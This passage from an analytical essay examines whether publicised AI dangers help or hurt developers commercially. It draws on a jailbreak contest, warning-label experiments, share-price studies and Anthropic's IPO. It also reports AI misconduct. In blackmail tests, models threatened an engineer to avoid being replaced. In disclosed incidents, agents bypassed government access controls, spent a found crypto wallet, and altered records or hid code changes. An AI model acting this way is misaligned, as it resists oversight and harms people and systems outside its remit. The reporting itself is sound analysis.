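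Even a contest that the company loses gives buyers a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes. Anthropic argued that real attackers would have a harder time than its participants. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in ordinary use it could have fixed weaknesses as people found them. But real attackers would have more than a week, and those who succeeded might keep quiet. They could also share a working method with unskilled people, so the failure of 335 of the 339 participants is not very reassuring.

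The contest's subject also limits its value to most buyers. A bank buying a customer assistant presumably worries more about leaks of account details, which the contest did not test, than about nerve gas. The bank would learn more from Anthropic's figures on side effects. The improved classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase that could have been due to chance. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%. The prototype that survived the private contest had refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

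Anthropic also let outside organisations attack the successor to these classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the British and American government institutes and FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions. Buyers would learn more from tests by such organisations than from a contest if the testers could choose their own targets and publish what they found.

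### The blackmail test

Anthropic first published a detailed assessment of a model's alignment in May 2025, in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one test, Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to expose the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. The company reported that Opus 4 preferred milder methods, such as pleading with managers, when they were available.

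In June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The Jerusalem Post later wrote that Opus 4 had attempted blackmail and other misconduct before its release "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios". The figure was the share of runs in a single scenario, which Anthropic had built to provoke this behaviour. The newspaper did say that the company was simulated and that other developers' models had behaved similarly.

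The blackmail story could count as criti-hype because it makes the model seem cunning and determined to survive, though finding an affair in a few emails and writing a threat takes little skill. The story would also hardly appeal to a firm about to give an assistant access to its email. The June study probably helped Anthropic more, because it turned an embarrassing fact about Claude into a problem for the whole industry. It was also good science, since testing Claude alone could not have shown whether other models behaved the same way.

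The repair gave Anthropic another chance for publicity. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's explanation that Claude learned the behaviour from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic said newer models no longer behaved this way. This is better news for a buyer than the original finding, but the improvement may apply only to the kind of situation Anthropic tested. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but also described agents altering records and hiding a change to a program's code.

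### Incidents that reached real systems

The blackmail took place in a fictional company, but some of the misbehaviour that companies reported in 2026 affected real ones. In September, OpenAI published six reports under a new framework for disclosing "misalignment", its word for models acting in ways their developer did not authorise or want. News organisations described the six reports differently. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) both use the word "rogue". CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* is more restrained, as is the Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), whose headline added that the company "vows to track it more closely".

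By mid-October the total had reached 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from late spring and that OpenAI took months to notice them or make them public. In one that OpenAI marked critical, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent some of the money to finish its task, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

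These incidents have mixed value as advertising. Getting past a website's access controls takes some ability and might impress a security team. Spending a stranger's money shows poor judgement, and the delay in noticing it shows that OpenAI's monitoring was poor. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, gave a less dramatic explanation than the rebellion that "rogue" suggests. If a program that scores a model during training fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. On this account, the fault lies largely with how OpenAI trained its models.

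The number 19 also does not show that OpenAI's models behave worse than other developers' models. A developer that never checked its logs would have nothing to disclose, so a customer who avoided OpenAI because of the total might choose a less careful supplier.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that some of Anthropic's most powerful models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic published a reassessment arguing that the models had stuck to the exercises they were given and had never hidden evidence. But it also disclosed that when it edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were not simulated, Mythos 5 still attacked them.

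Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) in October. It described Claude exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting round restrictions on data, and evading limits on one of its own tools. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those it had reported earlier.

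*Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) is a harsher headline than Anthropic's. Anthropic's phrase "unintended model actions" could also cover trivial errors. "Break into" may overstate the cases in which Claude only submitted a form, but most people would use it for exploiting a flaw to run commands on somebody else's server.

The case that got the most attention required almost no ability from the model and seems unlikely to have impressed customers or investors. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The website marked the tip as spam and never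 forwarded it, and the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them almost three months later. In a statement, the police reminded the company that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

The incidents also slowed both companies down. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic paused some of its own and had resumed most of it by September. These pauses resulted from the incidents rather than the publicity, since a responsible company would have needed to fix its training anyway. But telling the public about the problem would have made the pause harder to skip.

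### Australia and the Medicare breach

The Australian government's reaction to one incident shows more directly how disclosure can hurt a company. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government on September 10, in an email to a department's generic address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later, after a telephone call with Altman. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that the company had taken "way too long" to report it.

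The direct harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics, not anyone's personal medical data. The government still closed the portal, which researchers had used, and moved the data elsewhere. It also set up an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach.

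In November, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported plans for a new regulator, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government wanted "significant penalties". According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider making companies report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The review also proposed options for a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". The government did not publish the findings behind the recommendations. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that the breach had increased scrutiny of data centre approvals, which could affect uninvolved companies.

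Much of the anger was about the delay, so companies might decide to report sooner, but they might instead decide to keep quiet. Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting an incident does a company 10 units of harm, and that hiding it does 40 if somebody finds out. Hiding it then does the company less harm on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 10/40, or 25%. Australia's agencies had failed to notice the breach, so OpenAI could reasonably have thought discovery unlikely. Mandatory reporting with heavy penalties would change the calculation by increasing the harm of being found out.

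OpenAI reported the breach anyway, and did so through a generic email address, which is some evidence that it was not simply seeking publicity. It may have felt obliged to tell the government, or feared that investigators looking into the Hugging Face incident would eventually find this one too.

### When outsiders expose the failure

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. At the end of the month, researchers at the security company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that they had jailbroken R1 with all 50 of the harmful prompts they tried from a public benchmark. In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with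 8% for the American models it tested.

Several governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, but mostly for other reasons. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app because the company had not adequately explained what it did with personal data. South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months over privacy concerns. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices for national security reasons. These governments might well have done the same if R1 had refused all 50 prompts.

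The exposure does not seem to have driven many users away. According to the same American evaluation, downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The models were free and good, which probably explains most of the growth. Developers who download a model can also add their own guardrails, so weak ones may not bother them much. The figures cannot show whether downloads would have risen faster with better protection, and banks or hospitals may have stayed away without saying so.

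xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has gone further and advertised its looser restrictions. When it introduced its Grok chatbot in 2023, it promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. In 2025 it gave its image and video generator a "spicy" mode for sexual content. For customers who find other chatbots preachy, fewer guardrails are a reason to buy. This is a different appeal from that of visible containment, since xAI was selling permission rather than hidden power.

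In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised, and a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content. Within a week, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three of its competitors. But WIRED reported that xAI had lost a place in another programme because of the incident. Through that programme, the General Services Administration (GSA) was arranging to supply AI to federal agencies. In September, the GSA reached a deal with xAI after all, at 42 cents per agency for 18 months, a price that made the contract worth little in direct revenue.

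A worse scandal began at the end of December 2025, when users of X got Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service, and xAI later added stricter limits. During the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, though investors had presumably agreed to most of this earlier. Investors did not abandon the company, but this doesn't mean they approved of what Grok had done.

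A much smaller failure had much worse consequences for Anthropic. According to Willison (2026), its Fable 5 model went offline in June 2026 because of what the company called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The prizes in Anthropic's contest had depended on the same distinction between universal and non-universal jailbreaks, but it evidently didn't reassure the White House. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who had read the government's report and was not being paid by Anthropic, doubted that there had been any failure. In a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison quotes, she described Fable's help with finding and patching bugs as "the model working as intended".

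Personal relations were part of the reason. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) described clashes between Anthropic and the administration, including over an outside expert whom officials saw as a political opponent. Axios also noted that Anthropic had alarmed the administration with its model's cyber capabilities. A company that tells a government its model is dangerous gives officials a reason to act when the guardrails seem to fail. DeepSeek and xAI had staked less of their reputations on containment, which may be one reason their failures did less damage to their business.

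### Security companies' interest in failures

The companies that expose weak guardrails often sell protection against them. Cisco launched a product called AI Defense about two weeks before it published its results on DeepSeek. That same week, the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, and it also got worldwide publicity. The discovery was still useful, because DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

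A commercial interest can affect which results a company emphasises. In Cisco's comparison, 100% of the prompts worked on DeepSeek, 96% on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview. Cisco had found a real difference between models, but DeepSeek was less exceptional than its score suggested, because Llama resisted only two of the 50 prompts. A security company also has more reason to publicise a model that failed every test than one that passed, because failures help it sell protection.

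Governments can have an interest too. The US Commerce Secretary used the September evaluation of DeepSeek to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Still, the two organisations had different interests and used different tests, and both found DeepSeek's guardrails very weak. Cisco's prompts came from a public benchmark and DeepSeek's model was free to download, so a sceptic could check the result without trusting either organisation.

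## How customers and investors respond

DeepSeek gained users after researchers bypassed its guardrails, and xAI raised money during a scandal. Neither case shows what effect the publicity had, because nobody can observe the same company without it. An experiment can estimate that effect by showing a warning to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. Researchers can't run such an experiment on investors, but they can track how share prices move when news comes out.

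### What warnings do to users

Chatbots often flatter people and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings help. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no warning, and the other three each saw a different banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner only identified the chatbot as AI. A stronger one added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing.

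The mildest warning banner made no detectable difference. The two stronger banners slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their stated willingness to use it again, but the harshest had no more effect on these than the other. None of the banners detectably reduced the chatbot's influence. People who had seen a warning were about as sure that they were in the right as people who had not, and no more willing to apologise.

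Many chatbots carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared that line with fuller warnings in an experiment on health advice with 500 American adults. The comparison group of 116 saw only the standard line. The other 384 first read a set of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. Some sets covered the general risks of AI, others covered its risks in health, and some also explained how the models work. Everyone then looked at the same five prepared conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness. People who had read the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 in the comparison group.

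Both studies report their results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.15 puts the average person who saw the warning at about the 44th percentile of those who did not, and a *d* of −0.45 at about the 33rd.

| Warning | What it was meant to change | Effect (*d*) |
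|---|---|---|
| The chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong | Willingness to use it again | −0.15 |
| The same, plus harm to relationships and wellbeing | Willingness to use it again | −0.11 |
| The chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong | Belief that one is in the right | −0.08, could be chance |
| Cards on the risks of AI, against the standard line | Trust in AI for health information | −0.45 |
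| Health cards, against general cards | Trust in AI for health information | −0.26 |
| Cards on the risks of AI, against the standard line | Confidence in deciding when to rely on AI | −0.14, could be chance |

These results suggest that specific warnings have more effect than vague ones, and that neither kind makes the product more attractive. The effect also depended on the task. After reading the cards, people were less inclined to prefer AI to a search engine for medical questions, where a search engine is a reasonable substitute. Their preference for AI as a companion when they felt lonely hardly changed, and a search engine is a poor substitute for conversation.

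Neither study measured purchases. Participants rated their trust or intentions minutes after reading a warning, and those who read the cards had spent much longer thinking about risk than a customer who glances at a line of small print. The warnings also concerned defects rather than abilities a customer might want to buy. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that any warning advertises a product, but they leave largely untested the more plausible idea that a warning does so when it describes a useful but dangerous ability.

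Researchers could fairly easily design a direct test. They could show business buyers the same scores for the same model, tell a random half that the developer had restricted it because of its capabilities, and ask each buyer how much they would pay for access.

### When a warning adds to the appeal

Older consumer research shows that a warning can make people more willing to buy. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) showed smokers an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, with or without a health warning. Smokers who saw the warning bought fewer cigarettes than those who did not if delivery was the next day, but more if delivery was months away.

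Their explanation is that people think about distant purchases in more general terms, so the details of the side effects fade while the impression of an honest seller remains. AI companies sometimes create a similar delay. Anthropic described the dangers of Mythos two months before the public could use a model of the same class, and OpenAI warned about Astra in August and released it in September. But a company that buys AI usually tries it first, and the trial draws its attention back to the details. If Astra halts a legitimate task during the trial, the buyer is unlikely to be thinking about how frank OpenAI was in August.

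Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, found that learning of a minor drawback sometimes made people like a product more, because the drawback made its good points stand out. This worked when the flaw was trivial and came after the praise, and when people were not thinking hard. A developer could perhaps benefit in this way by praising its model and then admitting that it is a little too cautious. The effect probably does not extend to warnings that a model might help to kill everyone, since that flaw is not trivial, or to procurement departments, which are supposed to evaluate products carefully.

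Fear can also lead people to buy protection. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages generally work, and work better if they also tell people how to respond to the threat. A warning about AI-powered hackers that comes with an offer of AI-powered defence fits this pattern. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) report in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that by September 2026 the breach of Hugging Face had stirred up talk of rogue AI just as the developers were moving into cybersecurity. Their headline on OpenAI's and Anthropic's chance to profit from defensive tools ended "The Irony Is Lost on No One". Buyers of such tools need only believe that some company's model is dangerous, not that the seller's own model is unusually powerful, so one company's warning could lead customers to buy a competitor's product.

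The same newsletter noted that AI spending per employee dipped in August, according to data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Customers may have cut back because the incidents alarmed them, but many of their employees are also on holiday in August.

Zhou and colleagues describe earlier studies in which labels certifying an AI system as trustworthy made people more willing to use it. In one, certification raised trust before people had tried the system and made them less vigilant. These findings suggest that a company can benefit from a safety label even if the label means little, which is a good reason to worry about safety-washing.

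### What people tell pollsters

People say they distrust AI but keep using it. Most Americans expressed distrust in the Quinnipiac poll mentioned earlier. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the start of 2025. About two-thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it.

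Trust matters less when a bad result is easy to spot, so a person can distrust a chatbot and still ask it to shorten an email. But people also use chatbots where mistakes are harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues cite a poll in which 32% of American adults had asked a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year.

These polls cannot show that warnings by AI companies caused the distrust. Concern has grown along with use, and many people have now seen a chatbot make something up. Like Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, the polls also cover AI in general, so they are weak evidence of how customers choose between Claude and ChatGPT. If everybody distrusts AI somewhat, the company they distrust least may still benefit.

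### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the American military in 2026 comes closer to showing how customers behave when a company is penalised for a stand on safety. It was a kind of natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes circumstances much as a real experiment would. Anthropic refused to agree that the military could use its models for any lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

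At the end of that month, Claude's app rose to first place among free apps in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT. Given the timing, the dispute probably caused much of the rise, though Anthropic had also advertised at the Super Bowl three weeks earlier. It is less clear what about the dispute attracted people. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, and some ChatGPT users switched in protest, so Anthropic may have gained as much from anger at OpenAI as from admiration. Because the app is free to download, its chart position is also weak evidence about sales.

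Anthropic's revenue rose very fast, from $4.8 billion in the first quarter to an expected $10.9 billion in the second. But much of the growth came from businesses and programmers who used Claude to write software, and most of them probably cared more about the quality of the code than about autonomous weapons. Anthropic also announced Mythos in April, so quarterly totals cannot separate the effects of the two events.

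The direct loss was small by comparison. Anthropic was one of the four companies with Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the full amount would have been about 4% of its first-quarter revenue. The supply chain label could cost more, because it could discourage private companies that work for the military from doing business with Anthropic. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors in October that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

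The courts have not settled whether the Pentagon can label Anthropic a risk to national security. In August, a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case and was still appealing when it filed to sell shares.

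In this dispute, Anthropic publicised a limit on how customers could use its models, which is different from announcing that a model is dangerous. If the refusal won customers, it is better evidence that principles attract customers than that claims of danger do. But the military's willingness to fight for unrestricted use suggested that it considered the models valuable, and other buyers could have drawn the same conclusion. The dispute would then have worked as a capability signal, meaning anything from which an audience infers how powerful a model is.

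Anthropic's own records could help distinguish between these explanations. If its principles attracted consumers, an unusually large share of new subscribers should have joined during the dispute and stayed afterwards. If the supply chain label frightened businesses, Anthropic should have lost more sales among military contractors than among similar companies with no military work. It has not published the figures needed for either comparison.

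### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. Researchers first use earlier trading days to work out how the shares normally move with the market. They then calculate the return to expect on the day of the news and subtract it from the actual return:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βM*),

where *R* is the return on the company's shares, *M* is the return on the whole market, *β* is how strongly the shares usually follow the market, and *α* is their usual return on a day when the market does not move.

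Suppose that *α* is 0 and *β* is 1.2, so the shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. A newspaper reports that the company's chatbot has leaked customers' data. That day the market rises 1% but the shares fall 2%, so the abnormal return is −2% − 1.2%, or −3.2%. The next day the market falls 0.5% and the shares fall 1%. The expected return is −0.6%, so the abnormal return is −0.4%. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −3.6%, which is a loss of $1.8 billion for a company worth $50 billion.

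The method works best when the news is a surprise and nothing else happens to the company at the same time. It also measures the effects of the news and the event together. If a company's chatbot leaks data and its shares fall, some of the fall reflects the leak, which would have cost the company money even if the press had reported it a month later.

### What share prices show about AI

Investors seem to punish companies whose AI fails. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more harm than older ones. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, then privacy, then fairness.

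This order makes commercial sense, since an inaccurate product fails at the job customers pay for. It also gives some support to the distinction between defects and useful abilities, because investors evidently do not take news that an AI service works improperly as a sign that the company has something powerful.

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found a much larger average loss of 21.04%. But they looked at only five American firms, so one firm could account for most of that average. For example, the average would be the same if one firm lost 80% of its value and the other four lost 6.3% each. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. So small a loss suggests that investors mostly blamed the firms involved.

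Good news about AI can also raise share prices, including those of companies that don't build it. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models, to measure how closely each listed company's shares moved with growth in AI use. Over the five days around a leading developer's release of a model, the shares most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the difference to 0.9% and weakened the evidence for it. Releases from other developers had less effect.

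Investors therefore appear to learn something from a major release, but the study does not show whether warnings contribute to this. The exposed companies include retailers, which may just expect to benefit from better models. Researchers could examine the question more directly by comparing similarly capable models released with and without warnings about dangerous abilities. There may be too few releases with warnings for a reliable answer, particularly as Borri and colleagues' data end in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos.

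In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk, then tested whether shares that were sensitive to each kind of news earned higher returns on average. Investors normally demand higher returns for a risk they can't avoid by diversifying. Only news that Shen classified as being about misinformation had a reliable effect, of roughly half a percentage point a month.

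Even this result may have little to do with misinformation. The days with the most such news largely coincided with political developments, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen suggests that investors care about how clear AI policy is. News about malicious misuse, the type closest to the warnings about Mythos and Astra, had no reliable effect. Shen found too little distinct news about the safety of AI systems to test its effect. The study gives no sign that investors pay extra for danger, though it hardly shows that they ignore it.

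Few of these studies test the companies at the centre of the dispute. Anthropic had no public share price until November 2026. Google and Microsoft have long had one, but they sell so much else that news about one model may barely affect it. Before Anthropic's share sale, the closest substitute for a daily price was prediction markets, where people bet on what the company would be worth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that these markets implied a fall of only about 4% in Anthropic's value when investors learned that its growth had slowed in the third quarter.

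### What Anthropic told investors

A share sale is a good test of the argument that danger sells, because it is aimed at the investors whom critics mention most often. The company also has to describe both its risks and its attractions in the prospectus.

Anthropic mentions safety on the first page of the prospectus in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and says that its legal structure fits its commitment to AI safety. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. A single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

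Ordinary shareholders therefore had very little power. They could do almost nothing if the founders or the trust delayed a profitable model because it was dangerous, or if the company became less careful.

Anthropic also told investors that its focus on safety may be part of what draws customers, and that a lapse could therefore damage it disproportionately. This is the opposite of the argument that danger sells. Anthropic's account is plausible, given how much harder a narrow jailbreak hit the company than far worse failures hit DeepSeek. It is also convenient, because a company that believed danger attracted its customers would be unlikely to say so.

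The section on risks attracted the most attention. It runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called its contents "the wildest IPO risk factors in history". Anthropic told investors that models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail, and that their capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Nolan reports that it also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Anthropic said its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, which could make it harder to tell whether they were safe.

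The length of a filing's risk section is a poor measure of how frightening it is. The quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, although quantum computers are rarely predicted to cause human extinction. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business matters, such as its huge commitments to pay for computing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the section included little about the risks to everyone other than investors.

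Mowshowitz, a writer who takes extinction risk seriously, read the same document and thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. It mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most alignment problems as routine, and understated how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety.

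Mills and Mowshowitz disagree less than they seem to, because Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies selling shares, while Mowshowitz was comparing the filing with how dangerous he thinks AI is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A sentence saying that the technology "could pose" existential risks sounds restrained next to that estimate, but extraordinary next to Meta's filing.

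### What the danger-sells argument would have predicted

If Anthropic thought that danger impressed investors, it had an unusually good opportunity to emphasise it. The strongest version of the argument implies that the material Anthropic designed to attract buyers would contain vivid warnings, while a weaker version implies only that the warnings did not reduce demand.

Anthropic's sales material does not fit the strong version of the safety-washing claim. The website for its share sale opened with a quotation about scientific progress, economic growth and cures for major diseases. Its video for investors had 11 chapters, only one of which, "Frontier and safety research", had safety in its title. Three were about customers: a drug company, a consultancy and an insurer. The website gave the financial results below the video, including third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and more than 11,900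 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 in a year. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes Amodei as telling investors that AI could bring "an age of miracles", though he added that the company had to manage the risks carefully.

Anthropic put the existential warnings where the law required it to disclose risks, and used the space it controlled more freely to discuss benefits, customers and money. It still presented AI as immensely powerful, but talk of curing diseases conveys that power as effectively as warnings about threats to civilisation and frightens fewer people.

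A defender of the argument could reply that everyone likely to buy the shares had heard about Mythos by October, so Anthropic had no need to remind them. The defender could add that Anthropic's lawyers would probably have objected to a sales video about extinction, and that reporters gave the warnings a great deal of publicity without the video. These replies are reasonable, but they make the argument harder to test. If loud and quiet warnings both count as marketing, critics need some other evidence that warnings raise the share price.

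The State of AI, a website about the industry, offers a more careful version of the criticism. It argues that talking about existential risk had for years let Anthropic stand out from competitors with unusually little downside, and that the prospectus changes this because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. This seems right, since a blog post that exaggerates a danger carries little legal risk, whereas a registered share sale gives the company reasons to choose every word carefully. That may explain why Anthropic sounded calmer in October than it often had before, and it would explain this equally well whether the earlier warnings were sincere or exaggerated.

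### What became of the share sale

Anthropic (2026) priced its IPO shares at $83 on November 18, above the planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the amount raised at $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion set by SpaceX in June. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that up to 20% of the shares were for ordinary members of the public. When the sale closed two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had used their full option to buy extra shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at the sale price.

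A list of risks that included blackmail and extinction did not prevent the largest share sale in history. This supports the weak version of the argument, that warnings need not put investors off, but it doesn't show that the warnings helped. Buyers may have wanted shares in a fast-growing company despite the warnings, and the price might have been higher without them.

As a rough check, the table divides each of Anthropic's earlier valuations by four times a single quarter's revenue, to show how much investors paid for each dollar of yearly revenue.

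| Date (2026) | Valuation | Quarterly revenue used | Valuation per dollar of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | $4.8 billion (first quarter) | About $20 |
| May | $965 billion | $10.9 billion (second quarter, expected) | About $22 |
| November | $1.5 trillion | $17 billion (third quarter) | About $22 |

Between February and November, the public learned about the Pentagon dispute, Mythos, the government's shutdown of Fable 5 and agents that had got into other people's systems. Over the same period, the company's valuation nearly quadrupled, but investors paid about the same for each dollar of revenue. Sales growth is therefore enough to explain most of the rise.

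This comparison is crude. The November figure would be lower if it used revenue from the quarter then in progress, which was probably higher. Anthropic's growth had also slowed to 45% between the second and third quarters, which would normally make investors pay less per dollar of revenue, so something else may have kept the figure up. Mowshowitz blamed the slowdown mainly on disappointing models and strong competition from Astra, and expected growth to pick up again. The publicity could also have raised the valuation indirectly by bringing in some of the revenue. But the table suggests it is unlikely that fear by itself multiplied the company's value.

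Investors don't seem to have placed much value on strict safety commitments either. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development from its safety framework in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion, and its valuation kept rising. Investors may have welcomed a framework that could no longer delay a product, or they may never have read it. Either is possible, because revenue doubling in a quarter would hide a modest reward or penalty for safety.

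Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers can begin to measure how investors respond to publicised guardrails. They would learn most from announcements that separate a model's abilities from its restrictions. OpenAI, for example, announced Astra's delay in August and its perfect ExploitBench score in September. If Anthropic published a model's scores first and its restrictions a week later, the change in its share price after the second announcement would show whether investors valued the restrictions once they knew what the model could do.

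## How carmakers and airlines present safety

Airlines and carmakers have spent about a century selling products that can kill their customers, and have tried both boasting about safety and avoiding the subject. AI developers have been publicising the dangers of AI for only a few years.

### Why airlines avoided the subject

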